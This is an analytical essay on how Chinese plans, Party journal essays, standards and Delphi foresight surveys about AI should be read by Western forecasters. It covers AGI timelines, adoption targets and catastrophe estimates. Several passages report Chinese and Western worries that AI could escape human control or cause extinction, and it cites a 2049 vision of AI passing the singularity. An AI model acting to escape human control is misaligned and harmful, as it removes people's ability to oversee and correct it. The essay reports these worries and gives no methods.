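# What Chinese Official AI Plans and Foresight Studies Mean for Western Risk Forecasts

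## What are these documents, and who writes them?

The Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government discuss artificial intelligence (AI) extensively in leaders' speeches, five-year plans, ministry documents, technical frameworks, and essays in Party journals. State academies survey scientists about which advances will arrive and when, and universities and companies publish papers and statements. Forecasters in the United States and Europe estimate when AI will match human abilities, how governments will behave as it does, and how likely it is to lead to catastrophe. Many of those estimates depend on assumptions about what China expects and wants. The Chinese documents are the obvious place to check those assumptions, but they are easy to misread.

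Two documents from 2026 show why these sources are difficult to interpret. On 12 March the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, the country's main planning document for 2026 to 2030. The plan mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) in half a sentence, about exploring ways to develop it. Eight months later 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) warned in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, that AI might come to threaten human survival. The article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), lists no post or institution for Qing Yuan.

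China's leaders may have grown alarmed between spring and autumn, or either the plan or the essay may show what they believe while the other is for show. A forecaster can't tell which of these readings is right from the wording alone. It helps to know who wrote each text, who had to approve it, whom it obliges to act and which readers its writers had in mind.

### The order of authority

Statements by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, carry the most authority. They reach the public as speeches and as readouts, which are official summaries that state media print after meetings of the Politburo, the twenty-odd people at the top of the Party. An important readout on AI followed a Politburo study session in April 2025. Xi's speeches have no legal force, but officials treat each one as an instruction because their superiors judge them on how well they apply his line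 in their own field.

Five-Year Plans shape budgets, bureaucratic incentives and regulatory agendas for years, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's analysis of the latest plan. *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026) traces how that plan was made. A plenum, or full meeting, of the Party's Central Committee set economic priorities in July 2024. From January to October 2025, a working group under Xi sent six research teams to the provinces and reportedly condensed more than a million comments into some 1,500 suggestions. Another plenum issued recommendations that October, and the legislature approved the finished plan five months later. The plan is formally a state document, but the Party drove its drafting. *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, the plan's Chinese text, states in its opening lines that it was drafted from the Party's recommendations,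 chiefly to set out the state's strategic intentions.

Analysts disagree somewhat about how binding the plans are. Legislators passed a law on how the country makes and carries out such plans on the same day they approved the plan, as Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reported. PolicyCN's *National Development Planning Law* (2026) interprets the law as a move to take back discretion from ministries and local governments. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), however, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute says he thinks the plans long ago gave up real planning for high-level guidance. Harris makes a similar point, noting that in 2006 officials replaced the word for "plan" in the title, *jihua*, with the looser *guihua*. These views are compatible, because the plan commits officials to a direction and a handful of numerical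 targets but otherwise leaves them to work out the means, probably under closer supervision from Beijing than before.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues opinions, which rank below the plan. An opinion instructs ministries and provinces, which respond with their own implementation plans. The main one for AI is AI Plus, the August 2025 programme to spread the technology through the economy, government and daily life. Ministries then write documents for their own fields. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the macroeconomic planner, reports to the legislature each March on the past year and its plan for the next, most recently in 国家发展改革委's *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026). Companies often contribute to documents at this level. The industry ministry drew up its 2026 standards system for humanoid robots with more than 120 research institutes and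 firms, as 王 and 张 (2026) reported.

Standards committees rank lower, though their documents can be far more specific. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, in which its experts sort AI risks into types and match them with countermeasures. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guides the work. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0, from September 2024, as a "toolbox" and not a new hard law, so a company breaks no rule by ignoring it. Its main value was to prepare for binding rules. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and version 3.0 in 2026.

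Party journals and signed commentaries bind nobody. A *Qiushi* essay has the approval of the Party's own editors, and officials read the journal to learn the current line. A commentary in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, carries less weight when an outside expert supplies the views. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), published in January 2026 by 彭 and 曾 (2026), discussed AI that would surpass people. Peng Fei is a staff commentator at the paper, and Zeng Yi is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The ranking is rough in the middle, and one could argue for putting the journals above TC260, since the Party's leaders care more about doctrine than about technical checklists. The ranking also depends more on the speaker than on the outlet, so a speech by Xi keeps all of his authority when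 *Qiushi* prints it.

The remaining texts come from people who advise the state or do business under it. For a technology foresight study, a state academy or ministry institute asks experts which technologies will arrive and when. One example is the Chinese Academy of Engineering's study of engineering science and technology to 2035. Planners use these studies but are not bound by them, and the experts have less reason than a minister to distort their dates. University papers have even less official standing. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang et al., 2026), written for a Fudan University centre, discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the plan does not address. Geopolitechs judges that much of the academic debate has little influence on policy, though academic and policy circles overlap. The Fudan report's opening pages list a member of the China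 Electronics Standardization Institute alongside the professors.

Company statements come last. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity firm Qi-Anxin, told the March 2026 session of China's top political advisory body that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Qi proposed using more AI in cyber defence, which is Qi-Anxin's business.

### How a phrase travels

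Wording moves between these levels, often at a time we can date. In April 2025 Xi spoke of monitoring AI risks, giving early warning of them and responding to emergencies. Eleven months later the plan's drafters called for "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", a phrase that *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* traces to Xi's remarks. In November 2026 Qing Yuan asked for the same three items in the same order, preceded by laws and regulations. Policy also passes down to the standards committees. The announcement of Framework 2.0 describes the first version as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had launched in October 2023.

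Higher-ranking documents sometimes take their wording from lower-ranking ones. Many of the plan's phrases on AI repeat the State Council's AI Plus document of the previous August almost word for word.

Ten documents that share a phrase about AI emergencies are closer to one decision and nine copies than to ten officials independently reaching the same view. A forecaster learns more from what a drafter adds to the standard wording, or leaves out when others keep it. At the March 2026 session, for instance, most ministers only restated what was in the plan or the premier's annual report. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, went a little further and chose to "especially emphasize" safety, adding that AI must remain under people's control.

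### Expectation, commitment and message

An official who writes about AI may be stating an expectation (what the writer thinks will happen), making a commitment (what the government will try to bring about) or sending a message (what the writer wants some audience to believe or do). One sentence can combine these, and most misreadings come from mistaking one for another.

The plan's drafters draw part of this distinction themselves by labeling eight of their twenty numerical targets binding and twelve "expected". Raising the share of non-fossil energy from 21.7 to 25 percent is binding; raising life expectancy from 79.25 to 80 years is expected. But even an "expected" target is a poor guide to what officials privately expect. Harris finds many of the twenty loosely defined or easy to reach, which is what one would predict if the people who set targets also have to answer for them. Harris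 also describes how Gao Shanwen, a well-connected economist, said in Princeton in December 2024 that 3 to 4 percent was a more reasonable growth rate to expect over the next three to five years, although the official number would always be around 5. The authorities apparently censured him for saying so.

The messages in these documents are meant for particular readers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, explains the plan's bland phrase about the "orderly construction of computing infrastructure" as an order to local officials, who had been building data centres without regard to demor grid capacity. Other messages are meant for readers abroad. Qing Yuan complains of unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, and praises the AI cooperation body that opened in Shanghai in 2026. Developing countries are an obvious audience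 for that.

Each kind of statement needs its own check. Readers can compare an expectation with what later happened, and look for the money, staff, inspections and punishments that back a commitment. A message may be cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that may therefore reveal little about intentions. To check a message, readers can ask what the speaker would have written if the opposite were true.

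This makes the puzzling pair look less strange. The plan's half-sentence on AGI is a small commitment, since officials can now cite it when they fund research, but it gives no date and so expresses almost no expectation. The *Qiushi* warning commits nobody to anything. Qing Yuan presents a speech that Xi gave in July 2026 as the guide to policy but does not attribute the line about human survival to Xi. The line was not a slip, though. On 27 November, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) reprinted the whole passage around it on the journal's website, so somebody in the Party's publishing system was content for officials to read it again.

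The plan does not mention extinction, but this is weak evidence that its drafters dismiss the idea. They also left out the collapse of the property market in 2021 and 2022 and the coming fall in China's population, though they surely knew about both.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", protection from accidents and malfunctions, and "security", protection from enemies and criminals, so translators of these texts have to choose between them. Harris notes that the plan's chapter on national security uses the word in both senses, covering hostile foreign forces, food, energy and, it seems, computer networks. TC260's framework has "safety" in its English title, while the official announcement of version 2.0 gives the committee's name as the National Information *Security* Standardization Technical Committee, though the Chinese word is *anquan*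 in both. Qing Yuan uses it for the danger that AI escapes human control and, some paragraphs later, for the "national security" that certain governments stretch to cover AI.

*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and always choosing the same translation leads to mistakes. A reader who takes every *anquan* for "AI safety" will misread passages about hacking as concern about misaligned AI. For example, the previous Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, called for faster innovation in AI *anquan* technology, which *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* translates as "safety". But the phrase appeared in a passage on cybersecurity, next to a call for a more competitive cybersecurity industry, and "security" fits at least as well. A reader who always chooses "security" will conclude that Beijing cares only about spies, crime and censorship, and will miss real concern about AI systems that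 people cannot stop. The right translation depends on what the writer wants to protect, and from what. Where the text mentions loss of control (*shikong*), or keeping AI under human control, the writer means something close to what English-speaking researchers call AI safety.

### What Western forecasters predict

Forecasts about AI in the West answer three different questions, and the Chinese texts bear on each in a different way.

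Some Western forecasts predict when AI will reach a given capability. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, predicted that an equivalent of AGI could arrive within 12 to 24 months. In February Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "a near-term thing". Johanna Costigan, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, observes that the heads of such companies stand to gain whether they meet their dates or miss them. The closest Chinese counterparts to these predictions are the foresight studies and surveys of scientists rather than the plans, whose drafters avoid giving any date for AGI.

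Others are about whether a government will race, regulate, steal, retaliate or agree to limits. The most influential of these is the race assumption, the premise that the Chinese state is competing, or soon will be, to build AGI before the United States. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the race to AGI as a driving force of American technology policy. Plans, State Council opinions and the budgets behind them are the natural evidence on state behaviour, because they show what officials have to deliver.

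The last kind of forecast concerns catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), which disagrees with the alarm. Such an estimate relies on the other two kinds of forecast, since it depends on how soon powerful systems arrive and on whether rival governments hurry or hold back. In September 2026, estimates like this drew attention in China, where policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The editors of a Party journal have no special knowledge of whether advanced AI will turn on people, but what they print can bear on one part of the forecast, which is how Chinese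 officials would respond if they came to think that it might.

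## What do China's plans say AI will do by 2035?

Three documents contain most of the dated goals the Chinese state has set for AI as a whole. The oldest is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017, and the other two are AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan. The table lists the main goals by deadline (GDP is gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces in a year).

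| Deadline | 2017 plan | AI Plus | 15th Five-Year Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries; core AI industry above 150 billion yuan, related industries above 1 trillion | | |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies; core above 400 billion yuan, related above 5 trillion | | |
| 2027 | | Over 70 percent adoption of new smart terminals, agents and similar applications | |
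| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation; core above 1 trillion yuan, related above 10 trillion | Over 90 percent adoption; the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth | Core digital industries at 12.5 percent of GDP, up from 10.5 |
| 2035 | | Full entry into an "intelligent economy and society" | GDP per head at double its 2020 level |

### From building an industry to using it

China's 2017 AI plan focused mostly on the country's international rank. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the drafters concede that China still trailed developed nations in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. They aimed to catch up by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and lead overall by 2030.

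If the industry met each minimum yuan target exactly, core AI firms would grow by about 22 percent a year up to 2025 and 20 percent a year after that. Related industries, which the drafters expected AI to boost, would grow by 38 percent a year up to 2025 and then by only 15 percent. Years before anyone had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, the planners already expected fast growth that would later slow.

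By 2025 the State Council's plans focused on the use of AI, and its goals for AI Plus included no target for industry size in yuan. AI Plus was modelled on Internet Plus, a 2015 programme that moved taxis, restaurants and shops online and listed AI only as its eleventh sub-item, according to Geopolitechs. AI Plus covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants robots and drones on farms, AI tutors in schools, AI help with diagnosis in local clinics, and AI at every stage of factory work from design to operations. It set percentage targets for adoption in 2027 and 2030, but its 2035 goal has no number.

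The Five-Year Plan builds on AI Plus and adds detail about what the initiative needs. On chips, the plan's Chinese text calls for better advanced manufacturing, domestic equipment and materials, high-performance processors and dense memory. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan (about 60 billion euros) in additional chip subsidies.

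The drafters were more careful about computing power. AI Plus had called for faster deployment of ultra-large computing clusters, but the Five-Year Plan calls only for officials to study the case for building them. Much of the rest of its computing policy is about using existing capacity well by pooling it, renting it out and matching it to demand. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer attributes this interest in efficiency to American export controls on advanced chips.

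The drafters also want general-purpose models and specialised industry models to develop side by side, which *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* takes as a sign that Beijing isn't relying solely on ever larger models. They encourage work on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines). They plan shared training grounds for robots, models that combine planning with control of movement, and faster deployment of humanoid robots. They would use embodied AI first in dangerous jobs and jobs with labour shortages.

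The plan also sets up a mechanism to survey AI's effect on jobs and respond with retraining and help for people who have to change occupation. The drafters want AI to create jobs, and expect to keep urban unemployment below 5.5 percent through 2030, compared with 5.2 percent in 2025.

The plan's chapters on AI don't repeat the 70 and 90 percent figures from AI Plus, though the figures still stand because the plan orders the full implementation of AI Plus. None of the plan's twenty headline indicators measures AI directly. The closest is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which is "expected" and not binding. Since the drafters copied so much of AI Plus almost word for word, they probably left the percentages out on purpose. Perhaps they thought the figures were too vague to include with indicators such as life expectancy and forest cover.

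The number of times the plan mentions AI is less informative than the headlines suggest. The South China Morning Post's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) found 52 mentions in the draft, against 11 in the previous plan, while the newsletter found 30 in the approved version. The Chinese term for artificial intelligence appears a little over fifty times in the approved version, including headings and boxes, so the newsletter was probably counting passages.

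In March 2026, Zheng Shanjie, head of China's state economic planner, the NDRC, cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan* puts that at 1.47 trillion dollars. The 2017 plan set the same figure for related industries by 2030.

It is odd that a forecast about AI has stayed the same for nine years, given how much AI has changed. The planners may have been remarkably right in 2017, but it seems likelier that they kept the number while the definition of "AI-related" changed. This is hard to prove, since nearly every industry will be related to AI by 2030. The 10 trillion figure also can't be compared with GDP, because industry output usually counts total sales, including the cost of parts and materials, while GDP counts only the value that each firm adds.

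### What would a "penetration rate" measure?

The Chinese original of AI Plus uses the same phrase for both the 2027 and 2030 percentages, *yingyong pujilü* (应用普及率), which means roughly the rate at which an application has come into common use. English readers might miss this because CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the phrase in State Council (2025) as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030. The government's English summary on gov.cn uses "penetration rate".

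The State Council's percentage goals don't specify what to count or what total to divide it by, so commentators have interpreted them differently. Geopolitechs takes the 70 percent as a share of people and compares it with the spread of mobile payments between 2015 and 2018. *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025), published in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, applies it to the use of AI within the six fields. The South China Morning Post describes the 2030 goal as AI in 90 percent of the economy. *The Nation Sets the Tone for "AI Plus"* (2025), from the Chinese technology outlet Synced, takes 90 percent to mean nearly every industry and organisation and most individual users.

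These readings can give very different figures. In a hypothetical city where 85 percent of adults own a phone with an AI assistant, 40 percent of firms use an agent for something, and agents do 3 percent of all the work, the penetration rate could be 85, 40 or 3 percent.

The reading that is easiest to meet is quite plausible, because AI Plus lists phones and computers with built-in AI, connected cars, smart-home devices and wearables as new-generation terminals, and the Five-Year Plan has a similar list. If owning one such device is enough, people replacing their old phones would take China most of the way to 90 percent, and the figure would not measure how much work AI does. If the target instead refers to a share of the economy, meeting it would be one of the fastest technological changes any large country has gone through.

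It is unclear who is responsible for measuring it. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, found no guidance on how to measure it and notes that regions may adapt the programme to their own conditions. The State Council put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI Plus, but that does not necessarily include auditing it.

Local governments have adopted the number anyway. Chongqing, a southwestern municipality of some 32 million people, published its AI Plus action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*, in 2025. The plan sets targets of over 70 percent by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and over 80 percent by 2027. The city's plan for the years to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划*, followed in July 2026. It repeats the national target of 90 percent and adds a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core AI industry.

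That would be a quarter of the 2017 plan's target for the whole country's core AI industry by the same year. Chongqing may be very ambitious, but its officials may also be counting more kinds of firm. They also have good reason to calculate the adoption rate generously, since they will have to report progress on it.

### Will the 90 percent goal work?

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025), published a week after AI Plus came out, that the plan would not work. Singer starts with the earlier Internet Plus plan. Beijing announced what it wanted, local governments and private investors supplied the money, many projects failed, and enough succeeded to change the economy. Singer argues that this worked because money was plentiful. Investors were starting an average of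 238 new venture funds a year, and China's share of the world's equity funding for AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017.

By early 2025 venture funding for Chinese AI startups had fallen by nearly half in a year, and the second quarter's total of 4.7 billion dollars was the lowest in a decade. Singer thinks AI needs this money more than mobile payments did. Payment apps already worked, so companies only had to sign up users. Fitting AI to a hospital's medical routines, regulators and existing computers takes months or years. Without investors who will wait that long, most projects would stall. Slow growth and local debt limit how much the government can help.

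This is a good argument against the demanding reading of the target but a much weaker one against the easy reading, because consumers don't need venture capital to buy phones. Startup funding is also an incomplete measure of China's AI spending, because large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent can pay for development out of their own revenue, and factories can pay for their own software.

The key question is how long it will take to fit AI into each workplace, and Singer assumes that people will have to do most of that work. If AI agents could do some of it, the shortage of long-term investment would matter less, but a hospital would still need its regulator's approval and someone to take responsibility for mistakes. Singer doesn't conclude that China will fail at AI, and warns that Washington has underestimated China before, in energy, 5G and industrial robots.

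Arcesati reads the same figures as aspirations rather than predictions, and clearly not as KPIs (key performance indicators, which organisations use to grade staff). They show Party officials and companies where the centre wants them to put their effort, while provinces and ministries write the working instructions. One of these lower-level documents, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, has two appendices on using large models in industries such as aerospace, drugs and semiconductors, with more detail than most national AI policies.

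If that is right, the 90 percent target can work even if nobody ever measures whether it is met. Chongqing's decision to aim a year ahead fits this reading. So does the NDRC's promise, in the questions and answers it issued alongside AI Plus, to prevent "superficial or herd-like behavior", which planners wouldn't worry about if they expected officials to ignore them.

A signal of this kind can also prompt too strong a response. Arcesati reports that local governments are joining in despite being short of cash, and that many Chinese AI companies are struggling to make a profit. Officials could meet the target by buying devices that hardly anyone uses. Arcesati would rather track output per worker in each industry, which is much harder to inflate by handing out devices.

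The figures are poor estimates of how many people or firms will use AI in 2030, but fairly good evidence of where officials will direct money and attention until then. The United States Studies Centre judges China's record with ten-year industrial plans to be decent but imperfect, so some of that effort will probably produce results.

### A smooth curve

Together, the goals describe a steady, broad spread of AI into ordinary use. Adoption would climb quickly to 70 percent, then take three more years to reach 90 percent. The share of core digital industries in GDP would rise by two percentage points. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push*, the Five-Year Plan has the same priority, putting broad practical deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the technical frontier. Synced compares AI in 2035 to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything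 over decades.

The figures for the whole economy also suggest that planners expect AI to make workers more productive and move some of them into other jobs, not to replace most workers or multiply growth. Doubling GDP per head between 2020 and 2035 takes average growth of about 4.7 percent a year, roughly China's recent rate, and the plans put unemployment below 5.5 percent.

These targets should probably not change a forecaster's view much, since official targets are a poor guide to private expectations and no ministry can be told to deliver a sudden break on a given date. Planners who expected a break might have published nearly the same numbers, so the targets' likelihood ratio (how much more probable they are if planners expected a break than if they did not) is close to one. The employment measures are slightly more informative, because officials prepare surveys and retraining when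 they expect a disruption they can manage.

Some Western forecasters expect much faster progress through recursive self-improvement. In this scenario, AI systems take over most AI research within a few years. Each generation of systems does better research and so produces the next one sooner, until a decade's worth of progress takes a year or two.

AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan call for AI to speed up science. The Five-Year Plan names quantum technology, life sciences, new materials, new energy and 6G as the fields in which AI should work alongside other technologies, but it does not list AI research.

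Synced's editors go further than the planners. They cite an estimate by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, that the abilities of agents double about every seven months. That would be nearly six doublings from August 2025 to the end of 2028, or about a fiftyfold increase. Agents could then do many month-long tasks, and the editors conclude that 90 percent adoption by 2030 would naturally follow. They use METR's trend only to predict adoption, but an agent that can work alone for a month could also do a good deal of AI research, and then there is no obvious reason to expect a smooth curve.

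Both pictures can be true, partly because they describe different things. An adoption rate counts users, regardless of what the AI can do. A phone with an assistant counts the same in 2027 and 2030, even if the later assistant can do the work of a research team. A sudden advance could also happen in American laboratories while Chinese factories and clinics kept installing AI at their own pace, held back by the slow work that Singer describes. And the drafters gave no adoption figures for years after 2030, so a sudden advance in the early 2030s would not contradict anything they wrote about AI itself.

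China's plans and Western forecasts conflict over the wider economy. Someone who expects AI to automate research by 2028, but workplaces to absorb the results slowly, can accept nearly every Chinese goal for 2030. Someone who expects both to happen fast must also think that the unemployment figure is wrong, and probably that growth will exceed the planned path to 2035.

Chinese statistics show that output per worker grew by 6.1 percent in 2025, while the economy grew by 5 percent. A shrinking workforce explains some of that gap. The plan's indicator for 2026 to 2030 is only that output per worker should keep growing faster than GDP. If the gap widened to several times its present size, that would be much better evidence of a break than any adoption rate.

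## When do Chinese experts expect major advances?

China's planners give no year for AGI, and their dates for other goals are deadlines for officials. Predicted dates are easier to find in technology foresight studies. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, an advisory body of senior engineers, has run two large studies with the National Natural Science Foundation, one looking ahead to 2035 and the other to 2040.

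Both use a Delphi survey. Experts answer separately and anonymously in two rounds, and before the second they see how the group answered the first. In principle, this lets them learn from their colleagues without deferring to the most prominent ones. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method, and Japan adopted it for national surveys in the 1970s (Yuan 2025, *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight*).

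Yuan Like, who works at a foresight institute under China's science ministry, says that besides making predictions, these studies should produce priorities that "reflect the will of the state", steer spending across society and "reduce resistance to technological development". An expert who fills in the questionnaire is therefore both guessing the future and helping to choose what the state will fund.

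### Choosing what to ask about

Work on the 2035 study began in March 2015. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) describe the process in *Technology Foresight on China's Engineering Science and Technology to 2035*. The organisers divided engineering into 11 fields, from information and electronics to public security. They had too little time to consult widely on the topics, so they began with recent Chinese and foreign foresight lists, especially the science ministry's. Panels in each field then drafted candidate topics, checked some against counts of papers and patents, and asked the Academy's members for comments. Each topic was supposed to serve China's economic and social needs, and the organisers had to expect a breakthrough and wide use within ten or twenty years.

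In information and electronics this produced 51 topics. 安, 李 and colleagues (2017) report in *中国工程科技信息与电子领域2035技术预见研究* ("Technology foresight on information and electronics to 2035") that after the first round the organisers merged 13 topics into others, deleted two, created two by combining old ones and added one new one, leaving 39. The organisers also broke up a topic on intelligent information services and their security and spread its contents among the others. The rounds were most of a year apart, and one new topic isn't many for a field that changes as fast as computing.

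### From answers to a date

The pool began with about 8,000 experts, and about 2,000 more joined on colleagues' recommendations. The first round ran from August to October 2015 and the second from May to July 2016. For each topic, experts rated how important the technology was in itself and for the economy, society and national defence. They also judged how advanced Chinese research was, which country led and what the obstacles were. Finally, they gave three dates, called the topic's "realisation times": when the technology would work somewhere in the world, when it would work in China, and when Chinese society would be using it.

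Experts also rated their own familiarity with each topic. The organisers threw out answers from people who called themselves unfamiliar, about 1 percent of the total. In the Academy's later study, a person's familiarity sets how much that person's answer counts in the average. If expert *i* gives the year *t* and has the weight *w*, the group's date is

T = Σ(wᵢ × tᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Suppose an expert who knows a technology very well says 2024, one who knows it fairly well says 2028, and one who knows it a little says 2035. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 (invented for this example), the weighted average is late 2026, while a plain average would be 2029. Weighting by familiarity makes sense if knowledge improves forecasts, but the people who know a technology best are often the ones building it, and they may be too hopeful.

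An average can also hide disagreement. If half the experts say 2025 and half say 2055, the average is 2040, a year nobody chose. Japan's survey handles this better. Its organisers use the median, the middle answer. The questionnaire from MEXT, the Japanese science ministry, asks when a technology will work "somewhere in the world" and lets respondents tick "will not be realised" or "don't know". Those two options would matter a great deal in any question about AGI.

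The second round of the 2035 study collected 29,542 answers, or about 36 per topic. Each answer is one person's view of one topic, and an expert could answer on several topics, so there were fewer experts than answers. At that rate, information and electronics would have had roughly 1,400 answers. *中国工程科技农业领域2035技术预见研究* (2017), the agriculture team's paper, reports that 300 of the 796 invited experts replied and gave 1,306 answers on 41 topics.

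Universities employed 44 percent of the respondents and research institutes 32 percent, so only about a quarter came from business and government. Wang and colleagues say they still had to make the panel fully representative. The shortage of business respondents is a serious weakness in the AI results, because companies have built most of the leading AI systems since the survey.

Experts also review the figures as a last step. In agriculture, the ten highest-scoring topics all came from two subfields, crops and horticulture. The reviewers thought this was unfair to the other subfields and recommended taking the best topic from each subfield instead. That is a sensible way to share out attention, and possibly money, but it means the published priorities aren't simply what the survey found.

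### The dates for computing and data

안 and colleagues singled out three topics in information and electronics: big data, advanced computing, and a network that joins satellites to ground systems. Big data and advanced computing are closest to AI. The table gives the second-round dates, with the first-round date in brackets where it differed.

| Topic | Works somewhere in the world | Works in China | In use in Chinese society |
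|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Advanced computing | 2024 (2029) | 2026 (2031) | 2029 (2033) |
| Satellite-ground network | 2024 (2021) | 2027 (2026) | 2029 (2028) |

It is hard to say whether these predictions came true because they didn't specify a speed, a cost or a task. Internet companies were already handling enormous amounts of data in 2016, and "advanced computing" has no defined endpoint.

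The changes between rounds are more interesting than the dates. Chinese experts moved their forecasts for advanced computing four or five years earlier in less than a year. By contrast, Yokoo and Koshiba's *第10回科学技術予測調査「分野別科学技術予測」の詳細分析* found that when Japan's tenth national survey repeated its questions, the median date changed for only about a fifth of the topics, usually to two or three years later. For about half of the topics, the spread of answers shrank to around five years.

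An and colleagues partly attribute the new optimism to the high standard of Chinese research on advanced computing. Their own figures don't support this very well, since the experts' score for that research fell from 57 to 51 out of 100 between the rounds. The topic may have changed more than the experts' views did, because so many topics were merged between rounds, or different people may have answered.

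Another possible cause is politics. The second round took place in the first year of the 13th Five-Year Plan, when, as 安 and colleagues note, people in every field were holding intensive discussions and bringing their thinking into line. Big data rose from 21st to 1st place for technical importance. The satellite network rose from 18th to 3rd for usefulness, and the score for Chinese research on it rose by a third, which 安 and colleagues link to the state's drive to become an "internet power" and to new national projects. The experts may have been right to take this state funding into account, but if they did, their answers aren't fully independent of the government's plan.

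Across all 11 fields, the experts expected most technologies to work in China between 2024 and 2027 and to be in general use between 2026 and 2030. So although the study is named for 2035, it mostly covers the ten years or so after the survey and contains little about the early 2030s, the period a forecaster might most want information about.

### The 2040 study

The Academy began another foresight study in 2021. 周, 张 and colleagues (2024), in *中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用* ("The method of technology foresight to 2040 and its application"), report that 2,362 people completed the first round and 2,925 the second, about 30 percent of those invited. The second round covered 922 topics and produced 26,907 answers, about nine per person. This time, software scanned papers and patents and proposed topics, which experts selected and refined. The list of possible obstacles was also longer, and included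 restrictions by foreign countries and the danger or ethical risk of the technology itself.

The experts expected more than half of the topics to work somewhere in the world before 2028. They expected China to be up to four years behind on most of them, and level or ahead on 59. 周 and colleagues report these dates for the whole list and don't give separate dates for AI.

AI does appear in the final selections. The organisers chose 25 technologies with uses across many fields, including brain-computer interfaces and ways for machines to perceive and understand complex scenes. Of the 21 they judged disruptive, those closest to AI include virtual copies of the human body for medical research and brain-inspired computing, which 周 and colleagues hope will lead to "super-brain" chips and brain-like robots. They expect AI to change many industries, but they don't discuss AGI or self-improving AI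 in their account of the disruptive technologies.

The organisers also re-examined the earlier study, a step that 周 and colleagues say is still rare in China. Reviewers judged how mature each technology on the 2035 list had become, how far it had been achieved and whether it still mattered. They thought that about 17 percent of the topics should not go on a future list and that roughly another 20 percent needed revising.

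The other 63 percent were not necessarily successful predictions. Reviewers could drop a topic because it had already happened, or keep one because it hadn't. They also considered changes in strategy, which have nothing to do with accuracy.

Japan has better evidence because its officials have checked forecasts decades later. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (2010) reviewed topics from the first five national surveys, all at least twenty years old, and judged that about 70 percent had been achieved in some form. "In some form" is a generous standard, but the result still suggests that experts can often tell which of the technologies already under discussion will work.

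### Visions for 2049

The most dramatic Chinese document on future AI is "Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049", which the organisers of the Tengchong Scientists Forum, a conference in Yunnan province, published on 6 December 2025. It isn't a Delphi study. According to CGTN (2025), China's state-run international broadcaster, the forum's centre wrote it after a year of discussions with Shanghai AI Laboratory and research arms of Huawei, Tencent, China Mobile and a state power company.

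The first of its ten visions has AI passing the "technological singularity" and moving towards artificial superintelligence, helped by direct links between brains and machines. The singularity usually means the point at which AI progress, driven by AI itself, becomes too fast for people to follow. So a group that includes some of China's main technology companies has publicly said it expects something close to recursive self-improvement. The other visions include general-purpose robots in homes and factories, flying cars, commercial fusion power and an "Internet of Agents".

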